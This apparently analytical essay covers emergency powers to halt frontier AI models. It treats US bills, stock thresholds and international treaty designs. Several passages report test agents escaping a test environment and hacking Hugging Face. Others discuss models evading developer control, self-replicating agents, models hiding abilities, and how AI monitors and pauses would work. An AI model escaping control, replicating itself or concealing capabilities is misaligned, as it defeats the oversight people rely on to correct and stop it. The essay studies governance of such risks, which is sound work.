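Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The July text relies on judgement, as it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

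The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available
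- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The threshold is numerical, but the Secretary has to forecast the number of victims because the attack hasn't happened yet. The bill doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, and it defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", so two honest officials could disagree about the same evidence. Anthropic has proposed a bill with similar figures, according to *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* in Tom's Hardware.

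The drafters tried to make up for the loose trigger with tight procedures. The table compares them with those in Lieu's bill.

| Part | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Evidence | A determination, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | A preliminary determination for a provisional order, a written finding with reasons for a final one |
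| Sunset | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, with unlimited renewals |
| Conditions for lifting the order | None stated | The order must state them, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met |
| Report to Congress | Required, with no deadline | Within three days |
| Largest fine for each day of disobedience | $20 million | $10 million |

Under the July text, a provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days before the first renewal. The same Secretary would decide on each renewal, the arrangement that let US presidents extend national emergencies for decades. But each time, the Secretary would have to publish a new finding based on current facts, which a court could review.

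The weaker point is the first 45 days. A developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within another 30, with the burden of proof on the Secretary. But until a final order replaced the provisional one, a court could hear only a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The June order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the Secretary could have kept an identical order in force that long without a judge examining the evidence. Anthropic would, however, have been entitled to a statement of the order's basis and the conditions for lifting it, neither of which it got in June.

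The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to avoid the procedure could still give another reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign armies. A court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

### Applying both triggers to the July break-in

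Both bills appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cited this "inadvertent and autonomous hack", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Neither bill clearly covers the hack. The table assumes that both bills were already in force and that officials knew at the time what OpenAI later disclosed.

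| Stage in July 2026 | Order under the Kill Switch Act? | Order under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July: OpenAI finds a compromised internal service | Probably not, because the agents were still in a structured test | Only if the Secretary foresaw a catastrophe |
| 8 July: the agents reach the internet | Disputable | Only if the Secretary foresaw a catastrophe |
| 11 to 13 July: the agents break into Hugging Face | Probably, as a loss-of-control scenario | The conduct qualifies, but the known damage was far below $1 billion |
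| 20 July: OpenAI identifies its own agents | Probably | Only if the Secretary expected much worse to follow |

OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was part of a test, since the Kill Switch Act exempts testing. The government could have replied that Hugging Face's production servers were not a controlled environment. OpenAI might also have said that agents in a hacking exercise were pursuing the intended goal by unintended means, though the bill lists altering safety restrictions without permission as an example of lost control. The bill's text is dated 13 July, shortly after the break-in but a week before OpenAI traced it to its agents, so the exemption was written without knowledge of the test's role in the break-in.

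The Kill Switch Act may have another loophole, because it covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from "such technology". If a court took this to mean the particular model, an unreleased model would fall outside the law because it had earned nothing. A court might well prefer a broader reading, but a company could use the uncertainty to contest an order.

The FRONTIER Act avoids both problems because it covers development and internal use. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct the Act lists. The obstacle is the scale of the harm, though a Secretary could have argued that agents inside a company that distributes AI models might tamper with the models and harm thousands of users. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering, but the Secretary would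 have had to decide before anyone could be sure.

The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* identifies a gap between what the government would learn and what it could do. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report four kinds of incident, three of which need not involve any harm. The post interprets one of these, loss of control, as covering any escape from a test environment. The emergency power, however, covers only very large dangers. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, called an escape by AI agents "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Her statement supports disclosure but doesn't settle whether the government could have stopped the agents.

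Neither bill would have helped much with timing. Until OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, officials had no company to send an order to. The Kill Switch Act would have given OpenAI 15 days to report, until 4 August. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire independent auditors, who would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. An auditor who identified such a risk on 20 July could have waited until 23 July to refer it.

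OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July. An order on 21 July, the day of the company's public disclosure, might have brought that forward by up to four days, but it would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

### Later drafts and the states

After the break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models, Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Trahan released a revised version of the bill in November. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it kept the basic structure of a regulator in the Commerce Department, independent auditors and a government power to block dangerous models. Obernolte was not formally on the new bill, though Trahan was still talking to him.

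Trahan's revision also leaves stronger state laws in place. The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own new rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the July text was aimed at.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. In a November press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the draft's "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Used as a trigger, that phrase would leave at least as much to judgement as "imminent catastrophic risk".

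The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. That could address the main weakness of the July bills, since the evaluators might see a danger before the company chose to report it. But Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency power would start almost at once and most other measures only after 18 months. If the evaluators are among the measures that wait, the Secretary would have little independent information for deciding on emergencies until then.

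Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, requires approval before a developer may release an advanced model. Like other forms of prior approval, this makes defining an emergency in advance less important. The requirement alone would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI had not released the agents, which escaped from a test.

California's legislature had tried another approach in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and to consider any disruption to critical infrastructure when they did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

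### China's four levels

Under the American bills, an emergency either exists or doesn't, although an official can adjust the response. China's Emergency Response Law instead grades warnings of natural disasters, accidents and epidemics as blue, yellow, orange or red, in order of increasing severity. At blue and yellow, officials step up monitoring and warn the public. At orange and red, they can also evacuate people and close places at risk. TC260 based the phases of its AI emergency framework on this law.

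China also grades network security incidents, partly by numerical thresholds. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, direct losses above 100 million yuan, or about $14 million, put an incident in the top level. Operators generally have four hours to report a fairly serious incident, or one hour if it affects critical infrastructure. The Kill Switch Act sets its damage threshold about seven times as high and allows 15 days to report.

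Graded levels have a clear advantage for AI because they allow a response short of a full emergency. In January 2020, members of the WHO's Emergency Committee disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing, and an official who suspects a model of hiding its abilities might feel the same. A yellow warning could require the developer to preserve records and admit inspectors while the model kept running. Stopping the model would require an orange or red warning.

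But the levels don't remove the need for judgement. Officials can count the losses from a break-in only after it happens, so a warning has to rest on a forecast. A local official may also understate the level to avoid attention from superiors, or overstate it to avoid blame. An international authority could reduce this risk by publishing past cases for each level, so members could compare a new danger with earlier ones.

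### Thresholds that go out of date

A fixed numerical trigger can quickly become outdated, as stock exchanges found. In 1988 they agreed to halt trading if the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points, which was then about 12% of its value. They raised the trigger to 350 points in 1997, but share prices had risen so much that a 4.5% fall was enough to halt trading on 27 October that year. Prices fell further after trading resumed, and the market closed early, but prices recovered more than half of the loss the next day. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998.

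AI thresholds also face the opposite problem, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing power. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ basic operations, the same figure as in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Suppose, for illustration, that improved methods halve the computing power needed for a dangerous ability every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the emergency power would not cover it.

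The July text would let the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the system raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Raising the threshold would make sense if many harmless models came to exceed it, but if small models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law.

The Kill Switch Act is more flexible. Its initial threshold is $100 million worth of computing power. That sum buys more computation as chips improve, so the amount of computation needed to reach the threshold tends to rise automatically. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and could broaden or narrow them, but could not change the list of incidents. These updates would keep the law current, but they would also let the official who holds the emergency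 power decide whom it applies to.

A body with many members could separate the emergency thresholds from the list of permitted actions. A technical panel could revise the thresholds every six months, and the members could cancel a revision within 30 days. The list of actions would stay fixed, so the panel could bring a new kind of model under the mandate without expanding what the authority may do.

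### The cost of a false alarm

How sure an authority should be before it acts depends on what a mistake would cost. In a simple model, stopping a model is worthwhile if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm that stopping the model would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping it, which people bear whether or not the alarm is false.

Suppose a 72-hour pause would cost the developer $120 million and cost the hospitals, banks and other services that depend on the model $380 million, for a total of $500 million. If the feared attack would do $1 billion of damage, the authority should act only if it thinks the danger is more likely than not to be real. If the attack would do $50 billion of damage, a 1% chance is enough. No single standard of proof suits both cases, which makes it hard to write one into a mandate.

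In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. An order to stop a widely used AI model could do similar damage to the services that depend on it, particularly if hospitals got no warning.

Backup systems would reduce that cost and so let an authority act on weaker evidence. If hospitals and banks could switch to an older model within minutes, their losses in the example might fall from $380 million to $30 million. The pause would then cost $150 million in total, and a 15% chance of a billion-dollar attack would justify it. The Kill Switch Act lists switching to a backup or an earlier version among the steps the Secretary should consider requiring companies to prepare. Under the Act, the Secretary should also consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing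 the general rules, but not when giving an order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditors would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks, but the Secretary would not have to do so before issuing an emergency order. The Secretary could still limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access. A restriction on anonymous accounts, for instance, might stop an attacker without cutting off hospitals.

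### How much to leave to judgement

Critics of broad discretion worry about misuse and confusion. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that who would activate an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified all "remain dangerously unclear". They cite a poll from September 2026 in which half of US adults wanted AI development to pause. An official under such public pressure could describe many ordinary failures as a loss of control. A court would have little to compare the official's decision with, and a foreign government would have even less. Companies might hide problems, as some feared after the Fable 5 order, or avoid useful research.

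Defenders of discretion reply that precise rules protect people only against dangers that someone foresaw. The Kill Switch Act exempted structured testing for good reasons, yet a test had already gone wrong in a way its drafters had not expected. A longer list of emergencies could include that kind of incident but might not cover the next one, and it would show an attacker, or a developer's lawyers, how to stay just outside it. Congress never defined "unusual and exigent" for the Federal Reserve, which helped the Fed respond to crises as different as a failing insurer and a pandemic. On this view, it is better to let an official act on an unfamiliar danger and check the decision afterwards.

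The two sides disagree less if the mandate gives officials more discretion over small measures than over large ones. A three-day restriction on one use of a model does limited harm even if the official is wrong, so the official's judgement may be enough to trigger it. A suspension of several months should require a listed event or a published technical finding. The FRONTIER Act moves in this direction by requiring more evidence for a final order than for a provisional one. But 45 days is a long time to stop a company's main product on a preliminary determination.

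### Letting AI systems take some decisions

If an agent's copies double every hour, a person will apply even a well-written trigger too slowly. One proposal is to let AI systems make some emergency decisions themselves. A monitoring system could cut off any agent that tried to copy itself, without waiting for a duty officer. Neither July bill would let a machine issue a government order, because a Secretary has to make the determination, but a company could still use such a system on its own computers.

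Defining an emergency in advance allows a faster response. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out what was wrong. A system that recognised the pattern and stopped the orders within seconds would have prevented most of the loss.

The argument against letting a machine declare an emergency is that it can be wrong just as quickly. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. He was right; the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. A system that passed its warnings directly to the missile forces would have bypassed his judgment. An AI monitor built from the same model as the agents it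 watches might also share their flaws.

Even an accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms if dangerous agents are rare. Suppose it checks a million agent sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. If it catches nine of those but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

The effect of these alarms depends on what the monitor is allowed to do. Pausing one session for 15 minutes per alarm would hardly affect a million users, but switching off the whole model each time would make it unusable. People would also have to check about 1,009 alarms a day. At five minutes each, that would take 84 hours, or eleven people working eight-hour shifts.

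The rules would also have to cover an alarm that nobody answers. If the pause ended automatically after 15 minutes and the duty officer missed a real alarm at midnight, an agent that doubled its copies every hour from then on would have more than 200 times as many by eight in the morning. If the pause continued, a false alarm would mean that one user lost a night of work. Letting the pause continue is probably safer for a single session, but a pause on a system that runs a hospital's wards should probably end unless a person confirms it.

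## Whether powerful states would let an international authority act

An agreed trigger is of little use if the country hosting a dangerous model refuses to carry out the authority's order. The founders of the United Nations faced a similar problem in 1945. They let a small Security Council act for all members in an emergency, and won the strongest states' consent by giving each a veto over its decisions. Some proposals for AI would give the United States and China the same kind of veto.

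### Prompt action and the veto

In Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, member states give the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and security "in order to ensure prompt and effective action", and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25, they promise to carry out its decisions. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats, and the General Assembly, where all 193 member states vote, elects ten more members for two-year terms. Every Council member must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times so that the Council can meet at short notice.

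A UN Security Council decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, unless the matter is procedural. When the Council recommends ways to settle a dispute peacefully, members that are parties to the dispute must abstain. They don't have to abstain from votes on sanctions or military force, so a permanent member that starts a war can veto the response to it.

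When none of its five permanent members objects, the UN Security Council can act very quickly. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the same day the Council condemned the invasion and demanded that Iraq withdraw. Four days later it imposed a near-total trade embargo. But Iraq ignored the demand, and the Council has no army. The Council authorised force on 29 November, and a coalition led by the United States began bombing on 17 January 1991, 168 days after the invasion.

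The UN Security Council met quickly when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day eleven members voted for a draft resolution deploring the attack, three abstained, and Russia vetoed it. A faster procedure would not have helped, because the aggressor had a veto.

An AI authority modeled on the UN Security Council could order a developer in Brazil or South Korea to stop without that country's consent, but it would need the government's agreement to stop one in the United States or China, where most frontier developers work. The other members could not easily remove the veto, because they would have to amend the UN Charter. The reference entry *Security Council* notes that all five permanent members would have to approve the amendment.

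### Going around the veto

The General Assembly tried to get around the veto with its "Uniting for Peace" resolution of 3 November 1950. If a veto stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours and recommend measures, including the use of force. Nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call the session. The Council's vote is procedural, so it can't be vetoed, as the article *Charter of the United Nations* notes.

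This worked well during the Suez crisis. On 30 October 1956 Britain and France vetoed resolutions about Israel's attack on Egypt, an attack they had secretly planned with Israel. The Assembly met on 1 November and within hours called for a ceasefire. On 5 November it set up a command for the first UN peacekeeping force, and troops began to arrive in Egypt ten days later. But the United States also wanted Britain and France to leave, and it put heavy financial pressure on Britain.

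In 2022 nobody had comparable power over Russia. On 2 March, six days after the invasion of Ukraine began, the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia kept its troops in Ukraine.

These votes count against part of the speed objection, because an assembly of 193 states decided in under a week, though that would still be too slow for an AI agent that spreads within hours. The greater weakness of Uniting for Peace is that the Assembly can only recommend action. An AI treaty that let all its members vote after a veto would have the same weakness unless the states hosting the models had agreed in advance to obey the result.

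### The Emergency Platform

In March 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked for a much milder emergency power. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) proposed that the General Assembly give him "a standing authority" to convene an Emergency Platform. The platform would be a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, lenders, companies and experts, not a new organisation. It was meant for crises that hurt much of the world and several sectors at once, such as a pandemic or a large-scale cyberattack.

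The proposal had most of the features of a pre-authorized emergency power. The Assembly would grant the power to the Secretary-General. Before using it, he would consult the President of the Assembly, the governments concerned and the relevant agencies. He would also consider how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether existing bodies could cope. A platform would last for a limited period, which he could extend himself. He would report regularly to the Assembly, but the proposal included no procedure for the Assembly to end a platform early.

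The permitted actions were very weak. The Secretary-General could call people together, ask them for commitments and press them to keep their promises. He could not give orders to a state or a company, and he would have to respect every state's sovereignty.

Member states weakened even this proposal. The blog post *UN Secretary-General is asking for authority to call a global emergency* quotes a late draft of the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation. Instead of giving Guterres the authority straight away, the draft asked him to write procedures for emergency platforms and present them for consideration. The Assembly adopted the final version, the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), without a vote on 22 September 2024. Its *Action 54(a)* keeps only a commitment to "consider approaches" to such shocks "within existing authorities" and in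 consultation with member states. By the end of June 2025, more than two years after the original proposal, UN officials had formed an internal task team and written a short paper, and they planned to consult member states later that year.

States may have seen little need for a new power because Guterres could already do much of what he was asking for. In April 2022 he had set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance on his own initiative, and the Assembly welcomed it a month later. Still, if states would not give the Secretary-General standing authority to call a meeting, they are unlikely to give him authority to switch off a company's model.

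### MIRI's two drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published two draft agreements with much stronger powers. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the more recent one (November 2025), hope that nearly every country will join, but the United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, where both would have to approve every new measure. They could invite other countries to their debates and show them sensitive information, but those countries would have no vote. More countries might join the Council later, although MIRI's *Summary* says that it would "perhaps ultimately" still consist of those two.

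A technical body would do the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years. It could act in an emergency in two ways:

- If monitoring of a training run revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body could pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considered them safe.
- If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on computing power for training, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. A change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

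The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. A new limit would therefore need the support of both governments to last beyond 30 days, while a pause would continue until one of them vetoed it. If the technical body paused an American training run, the United States could restart it alone by vetoing the pause. But China could retaliate by refusing to approve the next American run, because any run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Fear of retaliation might make both governments reluctant to use their vetoes.

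The text is not entirely clear on whether a veto could cancel an emergency change during the first 30 days. A real treaty would have to settle this, because an emergency power is of little use if either government can cancel the change within an hour.

MIRI's earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, gives other countries far more control. All parties would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, to set overall policy and elect ten members of a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats but have no veto.

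The Director-General would have the same 30-day power as in the later draft. The council would try for 24 hours to reach consensus on keeping a change in force, then decide by a majority of those present and voting. If all 15 members voted, eight votes would be enough. Only a few decisions, including appointing or dismissing the Director-General and exempting certain activities from the limits on training, would need two thirds, or ten votes if everyone took part. The ten elected members could therefore confirm an emergency limit, or dismiss the Director-General, against the wishes of all five permanent members.

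The drafts also differ in who would get information about declared training runs. Under the earlier draft, the agency would keep it to itself unless it found a violation, in which case it would tell all parties enough to judge the case. Under the later draft, the technical body would share it with the United States and China.

The earlier draft fits the reply to the speed objection well because many countries write the rules, an office acts at once, and a council with members from every region decides whether the measure continues. But the United States and China would have to accept limits they could not block. Scher and colleagues justify the narrower council by "the underlying geopolitical realities". Their version would require less of those two countries but place substantial demands on everyone else. Other members would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100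 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips that could help someone develop superintelligence.

### National institutes and ready-made treaties

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would rely on AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, rather than on a new international agency to issue orders. The institutes would set a threshold of computing power and audit models above it during development. If they judged a model to pose an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to make sure its development paused.

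The institutes would therefore make the decision and governments would carry it out. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, but they give no voting rule for institutes that disagree. They also cite research suggesting that an institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own country. If so, the American institute would examine American models, and the others would have to trust its results. Many countries have no institute. Scholefield and colleagues mention regional institutes as a possible remedy, but until those exist, the treaty's members would be delegating the decision to the few states with both the models and the experts.

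Researchers at Chatham House want states to agree now on a treaty's main obligations and definitions, then sign it when a crisis creates the political will. They suggest writing it in separate modules, so that states could apply different parts to a banking system failure and an AI-designed pathogen. States would also agree on "red lines", or risks that nobody should accept. Crossing one would activate a prepared response, such as reporting a threat.

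Chatham House would let states postpone the hardest questions, including enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until they are ready to bring the treaty into force. This makes the treaty easier to draft, but a standing authority can't act until those questions are answered. The paper's emergency powers would belong mostly to national governments and take effect under conditions set in advance. For work across borders, Chatham House suggests rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' safety institutes, starting with groups of countries that already trust one another, such as the G7. These teams would diagnose the threat and advise governments, and could probably be ready much sooner than a global treaty.

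The table compares who would hold power under each design.

| Design | Who delegates | Who acts | Who can stop or ignore an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | All UN members | A council of 15 | Any of the five permanent members can veto it |
| Emergency Platform (2023 proposal) | The UN General Assembly | The Secretary-General | Nobody has to obey, because he cannot give orders |
| MIRI's earlier draft | All parties, with one vote each | The Director-General | A majority of a 15-member council can reject it |
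| MIRI's November 2025 draft | In practice, the United States and China | The technical body and its Director-General | Either government can veto it |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | All parties | Safety institutes judge and governments enforce | The host government can fail to enforce it |
| Chatham House's proposals | Mostly each country for itself | National authorities, with help from allies | The host government can decide not to act |

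Only MIRI's earlier draft combines a body with broad membership, a standing authority that can give orders, and no veto for the states that host the developers. The November 2025 draft would be fast, but the two states governing the system contain only about a fifth of the world's population. People who want decision rights shared more widely would gain little from it, except that neither country could run the system alone.

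### Who could carry out an order

Few countries could physically stop a frontier model. In a 2025 count by the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the AI supercomputing power in the sample and China had about 15%. An order that both countries ignored would therefore affect very little of the hardware.

Suppose a harmful agent has spread across the world's AI computers in those proportions and doubles every 12 hours. If every country except the United States and China shut down its share, 90% of the copies would survive, and the agent would regain its former size in less than two hours. If the United States joined in but China did not, 15% would survive, and the agent would need about 33 hours to recover, provided it could find enough computers. Engineers would then have some time to repair the flaws it was using, but only action by both countries could come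 close to stopping it.

Some other countries control parts of the chip supply chain. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The Netherlands and Taiwan could therefore threaten to cut off supplies to a state that broke the treaty. Such a threat could influence a government's decision over months or years, but it could not stop a model immediately, because a data centre keeps running when its owner can no longer buy new chips.

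Taiwan raises a further difficulty because China does not recognise it as a state and would object to its signing a treaty as one. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

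Even a host government that wanted to comply might lack the legal power to do so. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whose treaty rights it had violated. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the international ruling was not directly enforceable in American courts and that the president alone could not make it so. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August.

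An international order to stop an American model could meet the same obstacle unless Congress had already given such orders legal force. The two shutdown bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 would leave the decision to an American cabinet secretary. In the European Union, by contrast, the sale of Banco Popular took effect overnight because EU law applied directly to the bank. An AI treaty would need every country that hosts a leading developer to pass a similar law before a crisis.

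Whether a host government would obey also depends on whom the model threatens. If an American model were attacking American hospitals, the US government would want to stop it with or without an international order. If the model were attacking hospitals abroad while giving American companies or spies an advantage, an order would matter much more, but the government would have more reason to refuse it.

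### Reasons to expect refusal

The best reason to expect the United States and China to refuse is that they would give up the most. Chatham House argues that the US government has no incentive to limit its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them itself. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to secret model weights and training methods. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

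An emergency order is also harder to accept than a general limit because it usually applies to only one side. If an authority paused an American model while the closest Chinese competitor kept working, the US government would suspect that China had influenced the decision, and China would suspect the US if the roles were reversed. Neither could easily check the evidence without seeing the other's most sensitive research.

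States can also leave. The United States left the WHO even though the organisation could not force it to do anything. MIRI's later draft would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could try to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A powerful state might not cooperate.

### Reasons to expect consent

Powerful states might still agree, because governments' views can change quickly after a disaster. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a convention requiring governments to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The Soviet Union, which had been slow to tell its neighbours about Chernobyl, signed it. But states agreed only to share information, and the IAEA still has no power to shut down a reactor.

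From its study of past crises, Chatham House concludes that one is more likely to produce lasting agreement under certain conditions:

- The problem is clear and hard to deny.
- The harm affects all the major powers.
- Governments already trust the experts in the field.
- Suitable institutions already exist.

The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions, while COVID-19 did not, partly because governments argued about its origin and who was to blame. An AI agent that disrupted banks in New York and Shanghai on the same day might meet the conditions, but agreement would probably be harder if American officials believed China had released it on purpose.

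Evidence from tests could also help governments agree before a disaster. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion of tests convincing enough to justify a pause. One hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether access to a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Neither government would benefit from giving terrorists that ability, so they might agree more easily to a pause over that danger than to one over AI progress in general.

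A state might be less afraid of losing ground if a pause also bound its rivals. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits that required each to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads, and each could check on the other. They made those cuts over years, so the treaty is little evidence of how states would act in an emergency. But an AI authority could also treat rivals alike by pausing every training run of the same kind in rival countries. MIRI's technical body could do this, because its power covers whole classes of runs.

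Governments should find it much easier to accept a short pause that ends automatically than one that lasts until an international body declares the model safe. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so a 72-hour pause would shorten the American lead by less than 2%.

The best precedent for a narrow mandate is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote against it within 12 hours. No state has a veto. Powerful states have accepted a system in which officials act within hours unless a larger group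 stops them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections have two weaknesses as a precedent. The 1998 US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. And by 2025 no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, so the power, like the Chiang Mai fund, had gone unused for decades. It may still deter cheating, but nobody knows whether the United States or China would admit inspectors.

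An inspection is also a smaller imposition on a state than an order to halt its most valuable technology. Judging from these cases, powerful states would most easily accept a duty to report dangerous incidents, followed by inspections at short notice. A brief pause that applied equally to American and Chinese developers might be possible after a serious scare. Neither government seems likely to accept an open-ended power to stop its leading company, unless it kept a veto or had come to fear its own models more than its rival.

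### The UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies devoted to AI, but neither is an emergency authority. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise existing research in an annual report and can write shorter briefs on particular subjects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other interested groups, and the Assembly scheduled its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The mandate of both bodies excludes military uses of AI.

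In a crisis, the panel could publicly explain what scientists know about the danger, but it could not demand a company's records, test an unreleased model against the developer's wishes, declare an emergency or order anyone to stop. If a dangerous AI agent escaped in October, the next Dialogue might be nine months away. An agent from a military laboratory would fall outside the mandate of both bodies.

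The two bodies could be more useful before and after an emergency. Chatham House suggests that the Dialogue could host informal talks on ready-made agreements, where governments could explore ideas without committing themselves. It also proposes that a body such as the panel could examine afterwards what had failed. The panel might also help define triggers, for example by describing what counts as an agent escaping human control. Countries without their own AI experts would then have advice independent of the United States, China and the companies.

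Powerful states may not accept even that much. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, and the United States voted against.
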